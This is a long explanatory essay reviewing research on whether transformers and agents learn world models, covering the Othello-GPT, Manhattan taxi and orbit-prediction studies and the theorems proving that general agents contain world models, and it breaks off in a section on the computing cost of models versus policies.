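Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The best possible beliefs after different sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers applied linear regression to the network's internal vectors, each made of 64 numbers, and found a close copy of this fractal.

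The copy emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in held-out data, even when the researchers fitted the regression to only 20% of the data. The copy disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, so it was not simply an artifact of the regression.

In a second process, two random digits come before a third that shows whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) but not distances between the next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained only to predict the next digit. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

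These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For a board game or natural language, a full belief would have more dimensions than the network's vectors, so the network would have to compress it, and the theory doesn't yet cover what it would discard. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So perfect prediction may require the information but not this geometry, much as earlier examples showed for classifiers.

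### A board inside a game predictor

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested a larger hidden state and also checked whether the network uses it. They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The transcripts list only the squares where players placed discs, so the network never received the rules or saw a board.

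One version learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for testing. Another learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction of the random-game version was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games with that opening was only 0.02%.

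The researchers looked for the board by training probes, small classifiers that use a network's internal activity to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and checked which moves the network then predicted. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions had an average of 0.12 errors (missing legal moves plus added illegal ones), versus 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors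 instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

The format of that representation differs slightly from the one people would probably choose. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, found a linear representation by labelling discs according to whose turn it was instead of by colour. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and finding similar board features across all seven.

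### A street map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a network can pass such tests and still behave as if it had no coherent map. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

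All three networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. Someone with a map would allow the same onward journeys after either route. On a scale where 1 means complete consistency, the three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 journeys from the random-walk network, adding a false street only when real streets could not account for a journey. This map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers instead used correct journeys with random errors added at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

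Detours caused the clearest failures. The researchers introduced them by replacing the network's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, at a set share of steps. When 1% of steps were detours, the shortest-route network's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk network did much better, but it completed only 51% of journeys when 75% of steps were detours.

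In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the conclusion that the random-walk network lacks a map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal vectors over many rides that passed through it. Matching the network's vector on a new ride to the nearest average correctly identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

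To test whether the network uses its represented position, the researchers changed that position to an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that led from that intersection to the destination. It chose that turn in 8% of trials when the edit used random intersections instead, and never without an edit. The researchers also found a separate "goal compass" that represents the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but could seldom reach distant places.

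According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but makes errors because it loses track of its position on it. The network represents thousands of intersections in a space where 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation, so the intersections' vectors overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the vector for another intersection can become more active, and the network picks a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Strengthening the correct signal raised the network's success on the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9% and its consistency score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of position therefore explains some of the network's failures, but many remained after the correction.

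Their results for the other two networks support the original criticism.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Consistency score | Intersections identified reliably | Streets predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest after random changes | ~100% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The last column shows how often a linear probe predicted the next intersection when given a legal turn and an intersection that was not used to fit the probe. All three networks look almost perfect when judged on their next turn, but only one has an accurate map. Someone who wanted efficient directions would also naturally choose the shortest-route network.

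Even the good map, which is an accurate and useful world model, has an unusual geometry. Intersections tend to have similar vectors if they have the same legal turns, more so than if they are neighbours. People would be more likely to think of two corners as close if they were a block apart. The network's arrangement makes it more robust, because when it confuses two intersections with the same options, the turn it picks is often still legal.

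### Orbits without Newton's law

Someone can predict where a planet will be without knowing why it moves. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for many other kinds of motion. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

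Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force for 1% of the positions. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

In a larger test, the researchers applied symbolic regression to the network's predictions of the gravitational force's strength. This method searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same search recovered Newton's law when the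 predictions came from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The larger test depended on the planets' masses, which the network could hardly have learned from their positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. But this can't explain the poor predictions for our own solar system, because the researchers scaled those forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of the planet's mass. The network also failed when they simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses.

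Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, with a random starting vector. The network therefore began with no information about which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly in training. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates themselves and added a little noise during training, which made the predictions more stable.

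Even then, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. Newton's method needs only the last two. In the simulation's units, a planet at distance 1 from the sun accelerates towards it at a rate of 1, and the network gets a position every 0.2 units of time. Suppose the planet was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would repeat its last step and reach (1.02, 0.20). Gravity pulls it about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, so it reaches (0.98, 0.20).

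When Liu and colleagues limited a network to two positions, a linear probe could recover the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, the R² for force was about 0.9, but the probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to the earlier points and continue the curve.

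The ellipse-fitting network also predicted more accurately, because using many points makes it less sensitive to noise. Selecting for accuracy on these orbits would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. If something knocked the planet off course, the earlier points would not lie on its new ellipse, but the force rule would work again after two new positions. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to predict better in such unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

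### Arithmetic by many small rules

The taxi and orbit networks are small systems trained for one purpose. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four general language models, including the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, do simple arithmetic. They gave the models problems such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed.

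In the smaller Llama model, about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these units responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to a simple rule of this kind.

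Together, a few such rules can pick out one answer. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three. None of the rules carries out the subtraction, and the model doesn't have to remember the problem from its training data. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics". Children learn a different method, which applies the same steps to each column of digits and works for numbers of any length.

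The study covered only short problems that the models had answered correctly, with numbers up to about 1,000. The models are also old, and newer ones may do arithmetic differently. The same caveat applies to a 2024 test in which Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

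### How both sets of results can hold

The argument from hidden states concerns the best possible prediction, but a system can predict almost that well without a complete world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full.

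A network can also keep only the part of the state that its task requires. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often had mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those of the true board exactly. The researchers described the networks as recovering "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

Test scores also weight cases by how often they occur, so errors in rare cases barely lower them. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network's signal for its position became much weaker late in a ride if the destination was still far away. Such points made up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of one of the harder tests. If a network made an illegal turn at 2% of these points and nowhere else, 99.998% of its turns on ordinary rides would be legal. Over 80 turns, its chance of making at least one illegal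 turn would be about 0.2% on ordinary rides and 8% in the harder test.

Training data affect how much of the world a network needs to represent. A network trained only on shortest routes gains little from information about streets that efficient drivers avoid, while random walks include those streets too. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Varied data make it harder to score well with a partial model, which resembles the earlier argument that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

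The training objective matters too. Beckmann and colleagues tested a smaller random-walk network that was also trained to predict its own next internal state. It predicted 94.8% of streets correctly, compared with 81.9% for a network of the same size trained only to predict the next turn.

### What would count as a world model?

Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" should mean. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview quoted by Shai and colleagues that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Li and colleagues claim only that Othello-GPT represents the state of the game and uses that representation to choose moves. Beckmann and colleagues would replace the question of whether a system has a world model with several narrower ones, such as whether it has an accurate map,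 keeps track of its position and can find a route.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more sceptical. In her 2025 essays *LLMs and World Models*, she treats a world model as a compact, abstract representation that captures causes and supports predictions in new situations. A large collection of narrow rules falls short of that standard, even if probes can recover the state of a board from it. A 2024 analysis cited by Vafa and colleagues found such a collection in an Othello network. Mitchell suggests that people form abstract models partly because their memory, speed and energy are limited, and that machines may need similar constraints. Griffiths makes a similar argument about human limits. The orbit results offer some support for Mitchell's suggestion, since Newtonian forces appeared most clearly when Liu and colleagues restricted the network's memory.

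Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, argued in a 2025 essay that these models lack stable internal records of things in the world that they can update. He points to chatbots that can recite the rules of chess but still make illegal moves. He thinks developers should build explicit world models into AI systems, like the representation of the board in conventional chess programs.

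The taxi network made illegal turns despite having an accurate map, so an illegal move is weak evidence about what a system represents. But the network also loses track of its position on that map, which means it still lacks a reliable world model by Marcus's standard. Marcus and Beckmann's group could agree on all the measurements and still describe the network differently.

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi raise a different objection in *Beyond World Models* (2025): even a perfect world model could fall short of human understanding. One of their examples is a domino computer, in which chains of falling dominoes compute whether a number is prime. A system could track every domino and correctly predict that a particular one will stay standing. A person who understands the machine can give the better explanation that it stays standing because the number is prime. That explanation would also hold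 if the computer were made of something else.

Like the weather simulation described earlier, the domino tracker can predict what will happen but lacks a concept that people would use to explain it, so it lacks human-like structure. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that they draw on particular philosophical accounts of understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding consists of reliable prediction, including prediction of what an intervention would change, could reply that the domino tracker already has it. The example shows that predicting the dominoes doesn't require the concept of a prime number, but it doesn't rule out that a system with a world model could also have that concept.

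## Which tasks cannot be done well without a world model?

Some of the taxi and orbit networks predicted very well without a good world model, but they only had to predict. An agent (a system that chooses actions) changes the situation in which it next chooses, so it seems more likely to need a way to predict the effects of its actions.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is known for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem proves much less. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby treated this rule as the model.

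A thermostat has such a rule, since it turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it. But the same rule works in a bedroom that warms by a degree a minute and in a hall that warms by a degree an hour, so nobody could learn from the thermostat's behaviour how quickly the heating will warm the room. The rule can even be constant. If a fan keeps a cupboard at a steady temperature by running all the time, its rule is "always on", and that rule would count as a model of the cupboard.

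The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by responding to what it perceives, without representing the world internally.

### Goals of increasing depth

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a stronger theorem. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and always sees which state it is in. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. If the agent looks after a dog, for example, whistling when the dog is in the garden might bring it indoors 70% of the time. The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other.

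In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with limited error. This is a stricter standard than the one Othello-GPT met, because a representation of the current board is not enough by itself to predict what will follow a move.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a particular state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in a fixed order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might be told either to repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault.

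The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth n. A researcher can then estimate each transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, and the error of the estimate is at most

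√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, this is √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5,001 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

Making the goals about a hundred times deeper cuts the error to a tenth. Deeper goals can also offset a high failure rate. In the third row, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices still reveal the probability to within about 0.03. In the last row, the event is rare, and the possible error is twice its probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard at depth 51 without distinguishing an event that happens 1% of the time from one that never happens.

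### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on how often something will happen. Suppose the agent has to whistle ten times, each time with the dog back in the garden. It achieves the goal if it opens the front door first and the dog comes at most k times, or if it opens the back door first and the dog comes more than k times. If the dog comes 70% of the time, the chances are as follows.

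| k | Dog comes at most k times | Dog comes more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible agent opens the back door when k is 6 or less and the front door when k is 7 or more. A researcher who sees the switch at 7 subtracts 0.5 and divides by the number of whistles to get an estimate of 0.65. More whistles would make the estimate more precise. Each whistle adds two subgoals and the choice of door adds one, so a goal of depth 51 allows 25 whistles.

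A higher failure rate makes the switch point less certain. With δ = 0.1, the agent may choose the worse door only if its chance is at least 90% of the better door's, which never happens in this table. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse door at 6 or 7, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8 and the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

The researcher only needs to see the agent's first action for each goal. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole world model. The procedure infers the world model from the goals and the agent's choices, which is the reverse of using a world model and a goal to plan what to do.

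Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. For goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average.

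Each agent in the experiment learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan, so the experiment tests the procedure but not whether agents need world models. The procedure had no access to the agents' models, so recovering the probabilities was a real test, but an agent that learned its actions directly would have been more informative.

### Tasks with immediate results

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for immediate results without containing a world model. Suppose the agent has to achieve every goal with its next action. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If whistling and calling bring the dog indoors equally often, either choice is optimal whether the dog comes 1% of the time or 99%, so no procedure could recover that probability from the agent's choices.

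Whether a system needs a world model therefore depends on what developers score. An image classifier gives one answer and nothing later in the test depends on it, so scoring its accuracy doesn't create the need. The same is true of a chatbot if people rate each reply separately. An agent that has to complete many different tasks, each with many steps, is much closer to the case in the first theorem. Long tasks alone are not enough, because the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at many goals, and a chess program trained only to win has a single, very distant one.

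A system might have a world model it doesn't need, since it might learn more than its score requires. The result for immediate goals also concerns actions, not forecasts. If a system must give the probability of each possible next state and is scored by log loss, its best possible output is the transition probabilities themselves.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions. If the agent chooses partly at random, the researcher looks for the point where its more frequent choice changes.

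This works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for every bet would never have a failure rate above 0.5, because it would win half its bets and no agent can win more than all of them, but we could learn nothing from its choices. Random choices also weaken the guarantee. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, they raise the largest possible error from 0.105 to about 0.19 at depth 51, and from 0.011 to about 0.013 at depth 5,001.

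The same guarantee holds if the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks identical to it. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no time limit. The agent needs information about the dog only to choose which door to open. After that, it can act at random, and eventually it will have whistled ten times with the dog in the garden, though it may receive no sign that it has achieved the goal.

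Cifuentes acknowledges that this extension depends on how the goals are written. The goals refer to true states, such as where the dog really is. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden state. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Most practical tasks have a deadline, so the extension is less relevant to them than it first appears.

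Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses between two sequences of events, such as the dog coming r times in a row or refusing once. For a dog that comes 70% of the time, the chance of three in a row is 34%, which is better than the 30% chance of a refusal, but the chance of four in a row is only 24%. An optimal agent would therefore bet on the dog coming for r = 3 and on a refusal for r = 4. Those two choices are enough to show that the probability of the dog coming lies between 68% and 72%.

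### Average performance and memory

A guarantee for every goal is hard to check and probably hard to meet. Nayebi instead assumes that the agent has low average regret over a set of tests, where regret is its proportional shortfall from the best possible success rate.

The main step is to calculate what a wrong bet costs. Suppose an event has a probability of 80%. An agent that always bets on it wins 80% of the time. One that bets against it a tenth of the time wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, so its regret is 7.5%. In general,

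regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m),

where w is how often the agent makes the worse bet and m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. If the probability is close to one half, wrong bets cost almost nothing, so low regret says little about them. If the probability is far from one half, an agent with low regret must usually bet correctly.

When the agent can see the full state, the average error of the recovered probabilities is then at most about

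2/√N + r/0.75,

where N is the number of attempts in each goal and r is the average regret. This is one case of a more general formula. With 2,500 attempts and an average regret of 0.1, it gives 0.04 + 0.13 = 0.17. Longer goals shrink the first part but not the second. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, depth alone could make the error as small as anyone liked. With only an average guarantee, the agent's regret also has to fall.

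For an agent that can't see the full state, Nayebi defines the tests by what the agent would observe after a given sequence of actions. To keep its average regret low, the agent must correctly predict which observations are more likely than not, except when the probability is close to 50%. But simple bets do not reveal exact probabilities, because an agent would make the same bet on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance.

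A researcher can find the probability an agent assigns to an event by offering it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If the agent prefers the bet to a lottery with a 65% chance of winning, but prefers a 75% lottery to the bet, its estimate must lie between 65% and 75%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of just 1% raises this limit to 0.15.

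Nayebi's theorem on memory concerns situations that look the same but have different histories. Suppose a dog has gone through one of two doors, and both are now closed. An agent that opens the left door has an 80% chance of finding the dog if it went left, and a 20% chance if it went right. An agent that stores only what it sees now must treat the two cases alike. If they are equally common, it will win half its bets on whether it will find the dog, compared with 80% for an agent that remembers, so its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5%. An agent with lower regret on these tests must keep some record of where the dog went.

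Keeping track of the history improves accuracy here, unlike in the earlier example of the barking dog, because the history changes which bet is better. The pressure to keep track also depends on how often such cases arise. If they made up only 10% of the tests, ignoring them would produce an average regret of 3.75%, so an agent with a regret of 5% might have no record of the dog.

The result on modularity extends this to tests divided into separate groups. An agent with low overall regret must keep the distinctions that matter within each group, although the guarantee is weak for rare groups. Suppose the average regret is 1%, and the agent's memory confuses some pairs of histories that call for opposite bets, with a probability of at least 80% after one history and at most 20% after the other. These confusions can affect at most about 5% of the tests in a group that makes up half of all tests,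 but up to 53% in a group that makes up a twentieth of them.

Nayebi calls this informational modularity, meaning that the memory contains the information each group of tests requires. The network need not have a separate part for each group. The same units could store all the information in an entangled form, like the features in the retrained skull network. This makes the result weaker evidence for human-like structure than the word "modularity" may suggest.

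### Information in behaviour and models in use

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A lookup table illustrates the difference. The environment in their experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts per goal, k can take 26 values, so there are 52,000 bets. A table could list the right first action for each bet, along with directions for returning to each state. A researcher could recover the transition probabilities from this table, even though no part of it predicts what will happen next.

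Such a table would be impractical in a large environment. A network trained on only some of the goals also has to handle the rest, and a compact model of the environment would be one way to do that. This is a good reason to expect more than a lookup table, but it isn't part of what the theorem proves.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent without the required competence lacks a world model. The taxi network trained on random walks had an accurate map but lost track of its position, so it would fail at many long goals. Another agent could have a good model but plan badly with it.

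Agents that make identical bets can also differ in representational geometry, as the earlier example of two minimal memories showed. The states in the recovered world model come from the researcher's description of the environment. If that description consists of cells of air, as in a weather simulation, the model will be about cells of air, not storms.

A system with human-like structure would also represent causes, and the theorems guarantee only part of what people represent about them. Suppose a dog barks and a cat runs away within the same time step. The transition probabilities show how often the two happen together, but not which causes the other, and an agent can pursue its goals in that environment without knowing. Two of the researchers showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must learn more about causes. For example, if someone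 muzzled the dog, it would matter whether the barking had been frightening the cat.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can be optimal on all the tests for a fully visible environment without being able to say what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a dog comes half the time, whether the agent whistles or calls. In one world, the dog would respond at any given moment to both signals or to neither. In another, it would respond to exactly one of them. After a successful whistle, a call would also have worked in the first world but not in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds, so no score based on them can favour an agent that knows the difference.

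Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, where "model-free" means learning which actions to take without building an explicit world model. Their theorem doesn't rule out training agents this way, but it implies that if such training produced a sufficiently general agent, its behaviour would contain the information in a world model. Brooks could therefore be right that an agent needs no explicit model, but a general agent can't do without the information. The theorem also implies that if an environment is too complex or too poorly observed for anyone to learn its probabilities, no training method can guarantee success at a wide range of long goals there.

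### Do current agents meet the conditions?

Agents that write software or carry out tasks on the web often work through many steps, but their environments don't closely match the one the theorem assumes. These agents see only part of the system they are working on, and websites and software packages change. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so an agent can't always return to an earlier state and try again, which the betting goals require.

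Current agents also probably don't meet the competence assumption in its strict form. If an agent always fails at even one goal that another agent could achieve, its failure rate is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The small agents in the experiment failed in this way. Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a limited set of betting goals, but ordinary tests of agents don't include even those.

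Errors also accumulate over long tasks, so how much a long task reveals depends on the agent's reliability as well as the task's length. Suppose an agent's success rate, relative to the best possible one, falls by 1% with each additional subgoal, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ. Deeper goals tighten the theorem's guarantee at first, but the rising failure rate then outweighs the added depth. For P = 0.5, the guarantee is tightest at a depth of about 100, where the largest possible error is 0.12. If the success rate fell by only 0.1% per subgoal, the guarantee would be tightest at a depth of about 1,000, where the largest possible error would be 0.037.

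Nayebi's results fit current agents better because they allow for hidden states and occasional complete failures. But they apply only to the distinctions the tests check. A high average score on programming tasks could show that an agent must track a program's state, but not that it can predict much about dogs or people. Even for programs, the tests would have to include enough cases in which similar-looking situations call for opposite choices.

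Nayebi suggests that researchers could use the lottery method on the most capable agents. They might ask a programming agent to choose between betting that a change to the code will pass its tests and taking a lottery with a 75% chance of winning, then repeat the offer at other odds. This would show how well the agent can predict the effects of its changes, without researchers having to look inside it. But an agent could do well at such bets and still not use those predictions when it writes code.

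## Is a world model worth its computing cost?

A general agent's behaviour has to contain the information in a world model, but the agent can hold that information in different forms. It can keep an explicit model and plan with it, or it can keep a policy that gives an action for each situation. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the first approach model-based, and calls the second model-free if the policy is learned directly from experience.

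A system needs computing resources to learn an explicit model, store it, use it for each decision, and repair it when the world changes. Using the model adds to the system's inference compute, which is the computing a trained system needs for each answer or action. A policy needs resources for the same four things, but in different proportions. Developers have to provide all these resources, although an accuracy score doesn't measure them.

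The idea that a world model is worth the computation it requires is older than AI. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a small-scale model of the world in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how early AI researchers adopted this idea. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a hand-built model to answer questions about blocks on a table, but such models did not scale up to realistic settings. Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model, concluded that explicit representations "simply get in the way".

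His view is easiest to defend as a claim about efficiency, because a robot that looks at the world whenever it needs information has no model to store or repair, and its information is always current. But looking shows only the present, so the robot has to follow a route to find out where it leads. Zhu points out that physical trials take time, can damage things, and often can't start again from the same conditions.

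### A map, a table and a closed road

Suppose a town has 10,000 places, each with four possible moves to neighbouring places, and every street is two-way. A map of where each move leads takes 40,000 entries. A policy for reaching one destination, such as the station, lists the best move from each place and takes 10,000 entries. A table of the best moves for every destination takes 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million entries.

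A driver can plan with the map by searching outwards from the destination until the search reaches the driver's position. This takes up to 40,000 steps, because the search may have to check every move once, whereas looking up a move in a table takes one step. A search that covers the whole town finds the best move from every place, so one search can fill in the policy for one destination.

| | Entries to store | Steps to prepare | Steps per query | Repair after a road closes |
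|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 40,000 | 0 | Up to 40,000 | Change 2 entries |
| Policy for one destination | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 | Up to 40,000 steps |
| Table for every destination | 100 million | 400 million | 1 | Up to 400 million steps |

A driver who only goes to the station is better off with the policy, which takes a quarter of the map's storage and saves computing from the second query onwards. A full table for a driver who might go anywhere takes 10,000 searches, or 400 million steps, to fill. Each lookup then saves up to 40,000 steps, so the table saves computing overall after about 10,000 queries. Reaching that point would take somewhat more queries if some were for nearby places, because those searches stop early and replacing them saves fewer steps.

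A driver who plans more often reaches 10,000 queries sooner. Someone who plans once and follows the route makes one query per journey. In model predictive control, which Zhu describes, an agent plans several steps ahead, takes only the first step, and then plans again with the latest information. If the town is a square grid, an average journey has about 67 moves, so a driver who replans at every move would reach 10,000 queries after about 150 journeys.

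Road closures can reverse the result. A closure changes two entries in the map, one for each direction, and the next search will go around the closed road. In the full table, every destination whose routes used that road needs a new search, and the driver can't run those searches without a map. Suppose the town's drivers make 1,000 queries a day and rebuild the whole table after every closure. If a road closes every day, searching the map for each query takes up to 40 million steps a day, and rebuilding the table takes 400 million. If a road closes once every 30 days, searching takes up to 1.2 billion steps over that period, and the table takes fewer.

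A policy that nobody repairs can fail when conditions change. The taxi network trained on shortest routes, for example, failed on many journeys after only a few detours. Quanta Magazine treats robustness to such changes as the main reason to want a world model.

The map also takes fewer examples to learn. Driving along every street once in each direction reveals all 40,000 transitions. A learner that copied an expert's moves into the full table, without generalising from one entry to another, would need to see 100 million of them. Neural networks generalise, so they need far fewer examples and don't store a separate entry for every case. Whether a network needs more examples and memory for a model or for a policy depends on how complicated each one is.

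### Simple worlds with complicated best actions

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment that is simple to model but has an extremely complicated best policy. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, the first digit after the point drops off and the others move one place to the left. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1. It can also give up a little reward to add 1 at the Hth place after the shift, where H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

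With H = 4, suppose the state is 0.10110. Shifting the digits gives 0.0110, and adding 1 to the last digit gives 0.0111. The extra 1 reaches the front three steps later and earns a reward. The best policy is therefore to add 1 whenever digit H + 1 is 0.

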